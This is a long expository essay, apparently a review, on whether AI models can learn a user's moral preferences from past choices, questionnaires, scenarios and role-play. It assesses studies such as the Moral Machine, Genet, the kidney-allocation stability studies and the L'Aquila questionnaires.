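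About 1.3 million people from 233 countries and territories each faced 13 scenarios. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that their strongest preferences across cultures were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These results are useful for comparing populations, but we can learn very little from them about whether somebody would pay €5 or cancel on a friend, because the scenarios remove most of what complicates ordinary choices. The outcome is certain, the victims are strangers, and the respondent can't consult anyone, apologise or make amends later.

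Some researchers also doubt that such cases measure commitment to a theory. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that researchers have projected utilitarianism, "a radical and demanding philosophical theory", onto ordinary people. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may share the common view that numbers matter, yet feel no duty to give most of her income to strangers. Körner and Deutsch (2022) point out in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* that the usual dilemmas also mix up moral principle with the choice between acting and not acting, so a respondent who just dislikes intervening can look like a believer in strict duties. They wrote new dilemmas based on historical events, which their 789 participants found more realistic and less absurd.

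Artificial cases are still useful because a researcher can change one feature, keep the rest fixed and see whether the answer changes. This is how one would tell Marta and Jonas apart. A designer could use the same method with cases about prices and carbon schemes rather than deaths.

### Finding the user's theory

Some engineers have proposed giving a machine several moral theories and letting it reason from the one its user holds. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents a model for this, called Genet. It has three layers: a general template for moral theories, a set of "base theories" that fill in the template, and a version of a base theory for each person or business. Rautenbach and Keet modelled utilitarianism, egoism (the view that an act is right if it serves one's own interests), Kantianism and a Christian theory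 based on the Ten Commandments.

Each file lists principles and records whether consequences decide what is right, which kinds of beings matter morally, and how much weight to give a request from someone who is drunk or in distress. Users can adjust some theories within limits. A utilitarian may remove a need from the list of human needs that the theory seeks to satisfy, but may not add one. A Kantian may not change any of the principles.

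This design is attractive because a theory is compact and applies to cases nobody has foreseen. Rautenbach and Keet estimate that storing a person's moral views one by one could take gigabytes, whereas a theory fits into a few kilobytes. The file can also help explain a decision, because it lists the principles behind it.

To show that the theory makes a difference, Rautenbach and Keet use the case of Mia, an alcoholic who is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. If the file describes her as an egoist, the robot refuses, because the drink would damage her health and it gives little weight to a request made while drunk. If the file describes her as a Kantian, the robot pours the drink, because refusing would fail to respect her autonomy. But a Kantian could just as well argue that respecting a drunk person's autonomy requires protecting her from the drink. Rautenbach and Keet also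 show that a utilitarian bartender's answer depends on how far ahead he looks, since another drink might please the customer tonight, harm her tomorrow and persuade her to give up alcohol next week. Much of the decision therefore remains open even when the robot knows the user's theory.

Finding out which theory a user holds is a further problem, and Rautenbach and Keet only sketch a solution, a tool that would ask her a set of questions. In their example, if she cares more about intentions than consequences, the tool rules out utilitarianism and egoism, and if she is also not religious, only Kantianism is left. But the tool has only eliminated the other three options, and she may disagree with most of what Kant wrote. Rautenbach and Keet concede that people usually don't explicitly follow a theory, but they think everyone has some set of principles, perhaps without being aware of it.

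Matching a person's choices to a moral principle can be difficult even with plenty of answers, as the Moral Machine data show. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) measured how often the choices of 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas clearly fitted each of six principles. A single choice could fit several principles, and many choices were ambiguous. The wording of a principle also mattered. One version of utilitarianism counted human lives and another counted the years of life remaining, on the assumption that children were 10, older people were 60 and everyone would live to 85. Someone who saves one child instead of two older people saves 75 years of life instead of 50, which fits the second version and violates the first, but she may have chosen the child out of fondness for children and not because of either principle.

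Kuilman and colleagues also ignored the characters' sex, fitness and social status, because none of their principles depends on these traits. This is reasonable for measuring agreement with the principles. But if a respondent based her decisions on these traits, her profile would leave out her actual reasons.

A short questionnaire would describe Marta and Jonas no better. It might label Marta a utilitarian because she calculates and cares about more than her own interests. But she calculates about carbon and would never do so about visiting her mother in hospital. A consistent utilitarian assistant would also ask why she is spending €100 on a flight when other people need the money more. The questionnaire would label Jonas a Kantian because he isn't religious and cares little about results, but Genet's two Kantian principles don't predict that he will pay for his own emissions and refuse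 to pay for a stranger's.

Genet is especially weak on relationships, which are central to many everyday dilemmas. Apart from a commandment to respect parents, its base theories do not distinguish between a friend and a stranger. It also allows no exceptions to principles and gives them no weights, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two of them. Rautenbach and Keet suggest adding weights in future. If a designer added weights, exceptions and relationships, the file would describe the user's decision-making style, and the name of a theory at the top would add very little.

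## Whether a person's moral choices are stable enough to learn

An ethical profile is useful only if a person's past moral choices predict what she will choose in similar situations. This is true whether the profile lists what she paid for and declined or models how she makes decisions. If she ticks the carbon-offset box on Tuesday and leaves it empty on Thursday for no particular reason, an assistant can learn little from her choices, however good its method.

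Donati and colleagues write, "We assume that people are consistent in similar scenarios," though they know this may be false. People generally still regard a helpful person as helpful even if she has sometimes acted selfishly, and Donati and colleagues do the same. When a person acts out of character, the researchers presume that something interfered with her disposition, her tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Their example is a kind person who becomes curt at work because she is overwhelmed.

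This is often a sensible way to think about people, but it can make the premise impossible to disprove, because whenever she doesn't help, we can say that something interfered and still call her helpful. To make the premise testable, someone has to say in advance which situations count as similar and which interferences excuse an exception. The profile then has to predict her new choices better than a guess based on what most people do. Donati and colleagues' model doesn't include such a test. In their model, a single answer establishes a disposition if the respondent's reasons fit the action, so even someone who would answer differently next week is credited with one.

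### The situationist challenge

Situationists hold that behaviour depends much more on the details of a situation than on a person's character. Some of their oldest evidence comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), for which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one kind of test was a weak predictor of her honesty in another, with an average correlation of a little over 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Children were much more consistent when the two tests were nearly the same, such as two chances to copy from an answer key.

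The philosopher John Doris used findings like these to argue against traditional ideas of character, most fully in *Lack of Character* (2002). He reasons that if people had traits such as honesty or compassion, they would show them reliably across the many situations that call for them. Experiments suggest that people don't, and that trivial details can change how they act. He concludes that most people have no such traits.

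One of the experiments he relies on is John Darley and Daniel Batson's study of seminary students (1973), who passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help. Of those who thought they were late, 10% did, although some of them were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan.

Critics can question the first step of Doris's argument. A child may think it wrong to copy in a test but fine to lie to a strict aunt. A researcher who classed both as matters of honesty would see her as inconsistent, but she would be following her own standards. Some virtue ethicists reply instead that real virtue is rare, so experiments on ordinary people can't disprove it. That may save their theory, but it doesn't help an assistant, because most of its users will be ordinary people.

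The evidence for the second step is also weaker than it looks, because Darley and Batson observed each student only once. They showed that hurry matters a great deal to students on average, but every student could still have a stable rule about how late he is willing to be. Only repeated observations of the same person can show that he is inconsistent.

Doris does accept "local traits", which are stable but tied to narrow circumstances. If he is right, an ethical profile could well contain "pays carbon contributions under €10 on short flights", but it shouldn't contain a general score such as "generous: 4 out of 5".

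### Averages and patterns

Psychologists have replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person. In 1979, Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour averaged over many occasions is far more predictable than behaviour on one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if any two single choices correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *k* choices correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.2, this is 0.71 for sets of ten choices and 0.83 for sets of twenty. Single acts can therefore correlate weakly even when the differences between people are large and lasting.

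An assistant, however, usually has to get the next choice right, so predicting the average of the next ten is of little use. On the same assumptions, the average of ten past choices correlates at only about 0.38 with one new choice. Even an endless record of past choices could not raise this correlation above the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. Averaging strongly supports the idea that people have characters, but it is much less useful for predicting what this woman will do about the box on her next flight.

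These figures don't account for how similar the situations are, and an assistant can do better by grouping similar ones. In 1995, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality consists largely of "if … then" patterns. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp. Of two children who were equally aggressive overall, one might lash out when other children teased him and the other when an adult gave him a warning, and these patterns tended to recur. They depended on how the child understood the situation, which may differ from how an observer would describe it.

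William Fleeson (2001) combined the two replies. He had people report on their behavior several times a day. A typical person's behavior varied widely within a few days, but that person's average behavior and amount of variation hardly changed from week to week. A profile could record this variation instead of treating it as error.

Both replies help the L'Aquila proposal, but they also increase the amount of data it needs. If an assistant sorts a user's six flights a year by price, airline and how rushed she was, it may have only one flight in each category. Broader categories give it more examples but may mix cases she would treat differently.

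### Asking the same question again

The simplest test of stability is to ask people the same moral question twice. If their answers differ, the reason can't be that the situations being compared weren't similar enough.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two described kidney patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changed. On the controversial cases, they changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average. The spread around these averages was 14–15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed their answers and others often did. People changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult and when they took longer over it.

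Fewer than 50 people took part in each of these studies. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger study by several of the same researchers. Participants made 60 comparisons between patients in each of up to five sessions. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependent children, past drinking, record of violent crime and years on the waiting list. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues analysed responses from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

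On average, these participants gave a different answer from their usual one in 6–20% of cases, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven considerations favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly divided. People who took more considerations into account changed their answers more often.

Suppose someone choosing between two options gives her usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two of her answers will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so an assistant that copies a single past choice will be wrong in about a third of cases. An assistant that knew her usual answer would be wrong in a fifth, and it couldn't do better without knowing what makes her deviate.

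Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. Agreement between a participant's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer considerations as the study went on, while many of the others kept using a lot of them and changed the weight they gave to each.

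Software trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no software can predict arbitrary changes. But in three of four tests, the software's predictions for the unstable group also got worse with time after training, even within two weeks. An old profile of such a person may therefore be less accurate than a recent one.

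Kidney allocation may exaggerate the instability, because few people have a settled policy on whether a patient's drinking should count against her, whereas many have one on whether to tip. But *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found comparable results with trolley-style dilemmas. In that study, 288 people rated the same six acts twice, about a week apart, on a scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, similar to the figures for other moral questionnaires. Psychologists might consider that correlation nearly adequate, but a user would probably be less satisfied with an assistant that reversed one moral choice in seven.

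People's moral choices are unsteady, but they also differ from one person to another, and an individual profile can capture some of that difference. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compared models of individuals with models of groups, using kidney-allocation choices gathered over two weeks. The individual models predicted better in both of its datasets. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that software trained on one person's answers made fewer errors than a language model trained on everybody's.

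### What people say and what they do

All these studies used imaginary cases, so they tested whether people's stated preferences match the ones they state later. A respondent who says she would pay €5 for the climate doesn't have to pay it, whereas an assistant makes real choices.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared an imaginary dilemma with a live one. Students first rated ten trolley-style dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine delivered no shocks. Another 83 students only read a description of this scene and said whether they would press the button.

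In the imaginary version, 34% of students let the five mice take the shock, compared with 16% in the laboratory. The earlier ratings helped predict what students said they would do in the imaginary version. They did not significantly predict what the other students did in the laboratory, but they did predict how much those students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. The ratings therefore reflected something real about the students, though perhaps not how they would act.

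The experiment is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it first appears. Different students faced the imaginary and real versions, so it can't show how many would have contradicted their own answers. The odds ratio for the ratings' effect was 2.14 on the imaginary choice and 1.35 on the real one (1 means no effect), and the main text doesn't report a test of whether the two differ. The ratings also concerned which acts are appropriate, mostly with human lives at stake, but were used to predict a single act towards mice. A single act is difficult to predict even from a good measure, as the arithmetic on averages suggests.

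Other researchers have also compared hypothetical choices with real ones. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they published such comparisons in 2014 and 2015. The closest case to a checkout page may be a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bostyn et al. summarise. People were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. If small real temptations work the same way, users will appear more generous in a questionnaire than they are when spending real money.

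To predict a user's behaviour, an assistant should therefore give more weight to her real choices than to her answers about imaginary ones, and treat a new user's questionnaire answers as a first guess. Whether it should follow her behaviour or her beliefs is a separate question.

### Three reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the woman with the €100 ticket has paid the carbon contribution on eight of her last ten flights and now leaves the box empty. She may have been distracted, she may think this airline's scheme looks worse than the others, or she may have read about offsets and stopped believing in them. The record looks the same in all three cases, but the assistant should respond differently to each.

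If she was distracted, the empty box is noise and the assistant should go on paying, because her usual answer is a better guide than her latest one. Noise is most common in difficult cases, so the assistant should ask her about those. Her answer won't always be reliable, since someone who is evenly divided may answer differently tomorrow. This hardly matters when only €5 is at stake, because a person who is close to indifferent will be about as happy with either choice. It matters more if she has promised to help a friend move house on her father's birthday. The assistant should leave that decision to her, because she may be torn between the two while caring about both.

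When a difference in context is relevant, the person's profile should be detailed enough to include it, for example by distinguishing good offset schemes from bad ones. But some circumstances influence people without giving them a reason. An assistant that perfectly copied the seminary students would ignore a man in distress whenever they were running late. If the woman skips donations on busy days, her assistant could learn to skip them too, even though her schedule doesn't limit the assistant and she might be embarrassed to discover the pattern. The assistant should let a circumstance affect its choices only if she would accept it as a reason.

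If she has really changed her mind, the old record is misleading and the assistant should stop paying. The usual technical remedy is to give recent choices more weight. That makes the assistant quicker to notice a change, but also more likely to mistake a distracted moment for one. Methods designed to resist noise are slower to notice a real change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choosing between these methods requires knowing why people changed, which a record of choices doesn't show. For example, participants who came to rely on fewer considerations may have been tired, or may have worked out what they really cared about.

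If the woman still declined one time in five at random, a single refusal would be unremarkable, but three in a row would have a probability of only 0.2³, or 0.8%. After three refusals, something has probably changed, though it could be the airline's scheme rather than her view of offsets. The assistant could ask, "Just for this airline, or from now on?", and it would learn more from her answer than from another year of her flights.

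### People who want to change

A profile built from past conduct is a poor guide for someone who is dissatisfied with that conduct. Suppose the woman has declined 17 of 20 requests for contributions and decides in January that she wants to be more generous. An assistant that predicts her accurately will decline the next request. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between what a person wants and what she wants to want. A record of her choices shows at best what she wants, which in January differs from what she wants to want.

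The assistant may also make the old pattern harder for her to change. If it declines ten more contributions for her, she doesn't object, and it counts these as evidence, her profile will show 27 refusals out of 30, ten of them made by the assistant. It should record which choices were hers and not treat her silence about the others as agreement. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practising them, so even an assistant that gave generously on her behalf might not help her become generous, because she wouldn't be making the choice to give.

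The record can still be useful. People easily forget their own refusals, so someone who thinks of herself as generous may learn from seeing that she declined 17 times out of 20. She can also keep a resolution by telling the assistant in January to pay every contribution under €10, so that she doesn't have to decide again when she is tired.

But resolutions often fail, and an instruction from January may no longer express what she wants in June. The assistant could reasonably let the resolution override the record for a few months, then ask whether she wants to keep it. The profile would need to store the resolution and its date separately from her past choices. The decision to improve also has to be hers, not the assistant's.

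## Learning a profile from questionnaires, scenarios and role-play

A new assistant has no record of what its user pays for and what she declines. It can start by assuming that she is like most people, or it can ask her questions first. Members of the L'Aquila group have tried three ways of asking. The first was a questionnaire made up of personality and attitude scales, which students filled in in about 15 minutes. The second, a series of short moral scenarios, took 26 minutes on average. The third, a role-playing game, took one group of players just over two hours.

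### Values, foundations and ethics positions

Psychologists have been measuring people's moral outlooks for decades, so the group had plenty of existing questionnaires to choose from.

Shalom Schwartz measures values, which he defines as broad goals such as security, achievement or benevolence. His 1992 list had ten values, and a later version has 19. He arranges them in a circle. As *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values* (2025) explains, a value fits with its neighbours and conflicts with those on the opposite side, so someone who prizes self-direction tends to like stimulation too and care less about conformity. Most people approve of benevolence, so it is more informative to know what a particular person would rank above it.

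The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, measures which considerations a person treats as moral. The original version covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Respondents rate how relevant various facts, such as whether someone suffered, are when they judge right and wrong. They also rate how much they agree with moral statements.

Donelson Forsyth's 1980 Ethics Position Questionnaire measures idealism, the belief that people should never knowingly harm others, even slightly, and relativism, the doubt that any moral rule holds everywhere. High and low scores on the two give four types. Absolutists and situationists both want to avoid harm, but absolutists believe in universal rules while situationists judge each case separately. Subjectivists endorse neither universal rules nor the avoidance of harm. Exceptionists accept the rules but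 will break one if the benefits are large enough.

Each of these covers part of how a person makes decisions, but only in very general terms: what she wants, what she notices, or how she treats rules. A high score for protecting nature, which Schwartz counts under universalism, makes it more likely that the woman with the €100 ticket will pay for her emissions. The score doesn't show whether she trusts the airline's scheme or can spare the €5.

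These questionnaires have a mixed record of predicting conduct. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with reports of how often they did things that expressed those values. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation but only marginal for benevolence and conformity. They suspected that social pressure was the reason, since most people will help a friend whether or not they rank benevolence highly. This is a problem for an assistant, because benevolence is the value most relevant to giving up a place in a queue. In an experiment published in 1982, Forsyth and a colleague tempted students to cheat. The students' ethics positions did not predict who cheated, but they were related to how the students felt about it afterwards. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is best known for distinguishing American liberals, who stress care and fairness, from conservatives, who give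 more equal weight to all five foundations. It might help an assistant guess what she would do about the carbon box, but asking her how she votes would be quicker.

### Virtuous and opportunist students

In their first attempt, in 2022, Alfieri and colleagues combined a short form of Forsyth's questionnaire with scales from personality psychology. They recruited 330 students at the University of L'Aquila, with an average age of 20.5, and removed 13 whose scores were extreme, leaving 317.

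Each student received seven scores. Two were for idealism and relativism. Scores for honesty–humility and conscientiousness came from a standard personality inventory, and people who score high on these traits tend to be hard to talk into misconduct. Scores for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, and narcissism, a craving for admiration, came from a questionnaire on what psychologists call the "Dark Triad". The seventh score was for normativism, the belief that value comes from external norms. Students showed this belief by agreeing, for example, that keeping law and order is a government's most important duty.

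The scales were short, and some were rather unreliable. Psychologists check a scale's reliability by measuring how closely the answers to its items agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. The seven scales scored from 0.63 for idealism to 0.81 for narcissism, which Alfieri and colleagues considered satisfactory. These scores are adequate for comparing groups, but a common rule of thumb is that a scale should score about 0.9 before anyone uses it to make decisions about an individual, as an assistant would.

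Alfieri and colleagues then looked for clusters, or groups of students with similar scores. One method, which combines the most similar students into groups step by step, suggested two clusters. A second method, called k-means, assigned each student to the cluster whose average scores were closest to her own. The 210 students in the larger cluster were more idealistic, honest and conscientious, and less relativist, manipulative and narcissistic, than the other 107. Alfieri and colleagues called the larger cluster "virtuous" and the smaller one "opportunist". The two did not differ significantly in normativism.

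To check the result, they used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the seven scores that best separates the groups. It assigned 98.1% of the students to the correct group, even when it classified each student using weights calculated from all the others.

This figure is almost guaranteed because k-means had already defined the groups by the same seven scores. With two groups, k-means separates them by a straight boundary through the space of possible scores, and discriminant analysis fits the same kind of boundary. If someone sorted 317 people into "tall" and "short" at 170 cm and then found that height predicted the label 98% of the time, this would show that the cutoff was applied consistently, but not that people fall into two distinct height groups. Setting each student aside in turn doesn't remove the circularity, because the clustering that produced her label had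 included her.

The silhouette value is a better guide to whether the groups exist. It compares each student's closeness to her own group with her closeness to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it was 0.3, which Alfieri and colleagues describe as acceptable, but this suggests a continuous range of students divided in two more than it suggests two separate kinds of student.

The harder test was whether the groups differed in something that had played no part in forming them. The students also reported how often they violated other people's privacy (for instance by using a friend's photo without permission), used unlicensed software or infringed copyright in other ways, and took precautions such as reading privacy policies. On privacy violations, the comparison between the groups gave F(1, 315) = 26.09, with a probability below one in 10,000 that chance alone would produce such a difference.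 A reader can turn F into the share of the variance that group membership explains:

η² = 26.09 / (26.09 + 315) ≈ 0.076

The labels account for about 8% of the variation in how often students said they violated privacy, and the other 92% is variation among students with the same label. For copyright the labels account for 8.7%, and for caution 2%. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen "opportunist" would score higher on privacy violations than a randomly chosen "virtuous" student about two times in three. The difference between the groups is real, but an assistant that relied on it would misjudge many people.

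The 8% may be too high, because both sides of the comparison are self-reports from the same sitting. A student who wants to look good will deny both manipulating people and borrowing their photos, so her answers will agree regardless of what she does. But unreliable scales make real relationships look weaker. With a perfectly reliable scale for privacy violations, the figure would have been nearer 12%. Splitting people into two groups also loses information, because it treats a student just over the line like one at the far end. The seven separate scores would probably have predicted better than the label, but Alfieri and colleagues did not report that comparison.

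Alfieri and colleagues also tried four groups, to match Forsyth's four types. The "legalists" scored high on normativism but lowest of all on conscientiousness, and the "sensible" students cared little about external norms. The "virtuous" were the most conscientious and honest, and the "opportunists" were much more manipulative and narcissistic than everyone else. By the same calculation, the four groups explain about 7% of the variance in privacy violations, no more than the two groups did, and only the opportunists stood out on that measure. Alfieri and colleagues regarded the four-group version as work in progress.

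In 2022, they called the findings "very promising". A year later, Alfieri and colleagues, a partly different team, dropped the method, mainly because it predicted behaviour poorly. They had concluded that labelling someone an idealist or a Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how that person would act in particular circumstances. They also objected to judging users with such labels before the users had chosen anything. Few people would probably keep an assistant that had classified them as an "opportunist".

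### Thirteen scenarios, four reasons

The new team, which included several philosophers, wanted to ask people directly what they would do and why. They considered existing questionnaires, including those of Haidt and Graham and one by Oliver Scott Curry that divides morality into domains such as family, group, fairness and property. They rejected these because the questionnaires treat morality as something that happens between people, whereas Alfieri and colleagues think a person can do wrong when she is alone or with an animal. They also thought an answer about family might not apply outside the family.

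Their own questionnaire has thirteen scenarios, some set online and some offline. Respondents say yes or no to a proposed act, then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed on the choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences and respect for the law. The first two reasons represent consequentialist thinking, and the other two represent thinking in terms of principles, either one's own or society's. Respondents thus supply the preference behind each choice, which researchers have to guess in the Moral Machine.

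All this requires 65 responses. Of the 122 people who started the Italian version, 88 finished it, and Alfieri and colleagues analysed only their responses.

Each scenario was supposed to put pressure on a particular reason, so one test of the questionnaire was whether people rated that reason highest. Alfieri and colleagues give two main examples. One is the scenario about the ripe fruit in the private park. In the other, the respondent learns of a lie that damages the good name of someone she knows, and has to decide whether to tell that person. 76 people would leave the fruit, and 14 would keep quiet about the lie. These were their average ratings:

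| Reason | Would leave the fruit (76 people) | Would keep quiet about the lie (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| Consequences for me | 3.76 | 4.36 |
| Personal experiences | 4.01 | 4.43 |
| Respect for the law | 4.04 | 1.71 |

Alfieri and colleagues interpret the first column as showing concern for the law, and the second as showing that people who keep quiet mainly fear the consequences for themselves. The figures only partly support this. In the first column, respect for the law was rated just 0.03 points higher than personal experience, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 76 people. Among those who kept quiet, personal experience was rated slightly higher than fear of the consequences. Apart from personal experience, though, the expected reason was rated highest in both columns. The law ratings also make sense, with a high average for the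 fruit and a very low one for the lie.

Personal experience is a poor guide to how people differ because nearly everybody rates it close to the top of the scale, whatever they are asked and whatever they answer. Those who would tell the friend about the lie gave it 4.20 (the paper's text has 4.30), and those who wouldn't gave it 4.43. People who refused to change their exam grades gave it 4.23, and people who would donate to Wikipedia gave it 4.70. The wording probably made this worse. The researchers meant principles formed through experience, but a respondent could easily take the question to be whether she had ever been in such a situation, or just whether her past had made her who she is.

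Alfieri and colleagues admitted the shortcoming and planned to replace this rating with two others, one for how gratifying the choice is and one for how it makes a person look to others. Both would probably vary more, but neither measures moral principle. Someone who leaves the fruit because she thinks stealing is wrong, whatever the law says, would have no good place to record that reason.

The yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. Of the 88 people, 83 would leave their grades alone, 76 would leave the fruit, 74 would pass on the news of the lie, 70 would urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing, and only ten would give to Wikipedia. Someone who always guessed the majority answer would be right in 87% of these cases. Alfieri and colleagues presented their questionnaire as a method, with first results from a small sample, and did not test whether it predicts anything.

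The main argument for the questionnaire is that people who give the same answer can have very different reasons. Among people who would leave the fruit, ratings of how much the consequences for others mattered ranged from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is wide for a five-point scale. Some were thinking of the owner and others hardly at all. If these reasons are stable and people can report them accurately, they could help an assistant with cases that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Donati and colleagues later built their formal model on answers of this kind.

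### A game about a stolen identity

A three-line scenario leaves out most of what surrounds a real choice, such as the friend who is urging her on. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, tried to include some of that context. They object to fixed lists of values because a value can mean different things in different settings, and because people are not fully aware of their own values. They borrow the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman's idea of a "local moral world", in which values get their meaning from a person's experiences and relationships, and they try to find those values by watching people act and listening to how they explain themselves.

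Five women and five men aged between 21 and 66 played in two groups. Each played a character close to themselves in a story about digital privacy. A researcher acted as game master, narrating the story and playing the minor characters. In the story, an email invites the players to collect a prize at what seems to be a government office. The office is empty except for a computer containing files of their personal data. On the way out, a concierge asks for help with his new smartphone. Later, the players can download an illegal tool to trace the sender, or go to the police. The trail leads to the game master, who sent the emails.

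During play, the participants kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and regrets. They could ask ChatGPT for advice, much as people do in life, and their questions showed what they didn't understand. Afterwards they discussed the game and told stories about similar experiences of their own. The researchers combined all this with their own notes into a "narrative table" for each player. The table recorded what the player chose in each scene, how the surroundings and the other players influenced the choice, and how the player judged it later.

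The role-play revealed some things that a personality scale would not have. One player refused to report the fraud to the police because an institution had neglected a similar complaint in the past. A general score for respect for authority would not have captured this reason, which matters because the same player might well report a fraud to a bank.

De Ninno and colleagues gave the tables to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, along with a description of the game and an introduction to narrative anthropology. They asked it to write a moral portrait of each player. The portrait of one participant, G05, describes a "persistent tension between normative awareness and situated vulnerability", meaning that G05 knows what is safe but doesn't always do it. More usefully, it also describes how G05 gave away an email address under pressure from the other players, refused to enter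 a credit card number, and used public Wi-Fi when it seemed urgent, then decided that this had been a mistake.

A few days after the game, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, and the model used the portraits to predict their answers with 81% accuracy. A second version of the model, which had the tables and the description of the game but no anthropology, got 68% right. A third, which had only the tables, got 51%, about the same as chance.

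De Ninno and colleagues conclude that how a model interprets the data matters, as well as the data itself. The 30-point gap between the first and third versions is large enough to take seriously even in a study this small. The 13 points they credit to anthropology are less certain, because with ten players and ten questions they amount to only 13 answers. The introduction to anthropology was also long and detailed, and told the model to look for hesitation, group pressure and the difference between what people say and what they do. Any careful set of instructions might have had the same effect.

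A more serious doubt is that the cautious answer to all ten questions is no. Players had to say, for example, whether they would scan an unknown QR code for a discount, join a free airport network, open an urgent attachment, or buy cheap shoes from an unfamiliar website. If they said no eight times out of ten, a program that always predicted "no" would score 80% without using any information about them. De Ninno and colleagues do not report that baseline, but they mention that the weakest version predicted that G05 would enter card details on the shoe site. This suggests that it lost points by predicting reckless choices where "no" would have been right.

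The game may also have made the players more careful. G05 had routinely used public Wi-Fi and learned from the story that it was risky. People who have just played the victims of a fraud are likely to be warier than usual a few days later, and a model given the plot could predict this for all of them. That would also help explain why the description of the game improved the results.

The researchers could easily settle much of this by giving the model the wrong player's portrait and measuring how far its accuracy falls. If accuracy stays near 81%, the model has learned how people in general behave after this particular game. If it drops sharply, the portraits contain information about the individual.

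The model's explanations are no substitute for such a test. It correctly predicted that G04, an anxious player who had once been scammed, would refuse to give personal details to a celebrity quiz, and it gave the earlier scam as the reason. This explanation is plausible, but most people with G04's history would refuse, as would many without it, and a language model can explain a wrong prediction just as fluently.

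Its clearest failure was with G08, a player with a background in law enforcement who spoke confidently about online security and often swayed the group. When a situation was uncertain, though, G08 left the decision to the others, so the game never tested this expertise. In the questionnaire, G08 scanned the QR code without checking where it came from. The version with anthropology predicted only six of G08's ten answers, no more than the version without it. De Ninno and colleagues conclude that a portrait needs to cover both what someone values and how well they understand a subject. G04 also tended to defer to the others. This is a weakness of playing in groups, because a person who goes along with four companions may choose quite differently when buying something online alone.

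The study's test may also have measured prudence more than ethics. Helping the concierge was a moral choice, and perhaps the decision about illegal software was too, but the ten test questions are mostly about protecting oneself. Only the question about unlocking a stranger's phone to find its owner plainly involves someone else's interests. A model could predict the player's answers to the other nine perfectly and still fail to predict whether she would pay €5 for the climate.

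De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They describe it as a proof of concept with ten people from a similar cultural background, in a single domain, with one researcher who both ran the game and observed it. In the revised version, they add that they compared predictions with answers to see whether the portraits plausibly reflected the players' values, not to show that the model can predict behaviour as such. This claim is more modest and fits the evidence better. The portraits were meant to help software designers understand their users early in a project, when a designer can read one critically and go back to the person with questions. An assistant that acted on a portrait would have to turn each paragraph into decisions, and if it declined to do something, its user would have trouble finding which sentence had led to that decision.

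The method can in principle be applied to other subjects, since the rules of the game stay the same and only the scenes change. For the woman with the ticket, someone would have to write a story about travel and climate, and she would need a free afternoon and other players. De Ninno and colleagues suggest that language models could eventually run the game and play the minor characters. This would save the researcher time, but the user would still have to set aside time to play.

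## Turning answers into rules an assistant can act on

Suppose a user answers in a questionnaire that she would stay at the post office to help the clerk if the queuing machine broke down. Later, her assistant could offer her early slot in an electronic queue to a man in a wheelchair. The questionnaire didn't cover wheelchairs or swapping places. To use her answer, the assistant needs a description of helping the clerk that is general enough to apply to the queue and precise enough for it to compare with the new situation.

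Donati and colleagues' 2026 model represents a person's soft ethics as a set of dispositions. Philosophers first worked out the idea of a disposition for ordinary objects. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it on a hard floor. On the simplest analysis, having a disposition just means that one would do a certain thing in certain conditions. A person is helpful, then, if she would choose to help when somebody needed it and she was able to.

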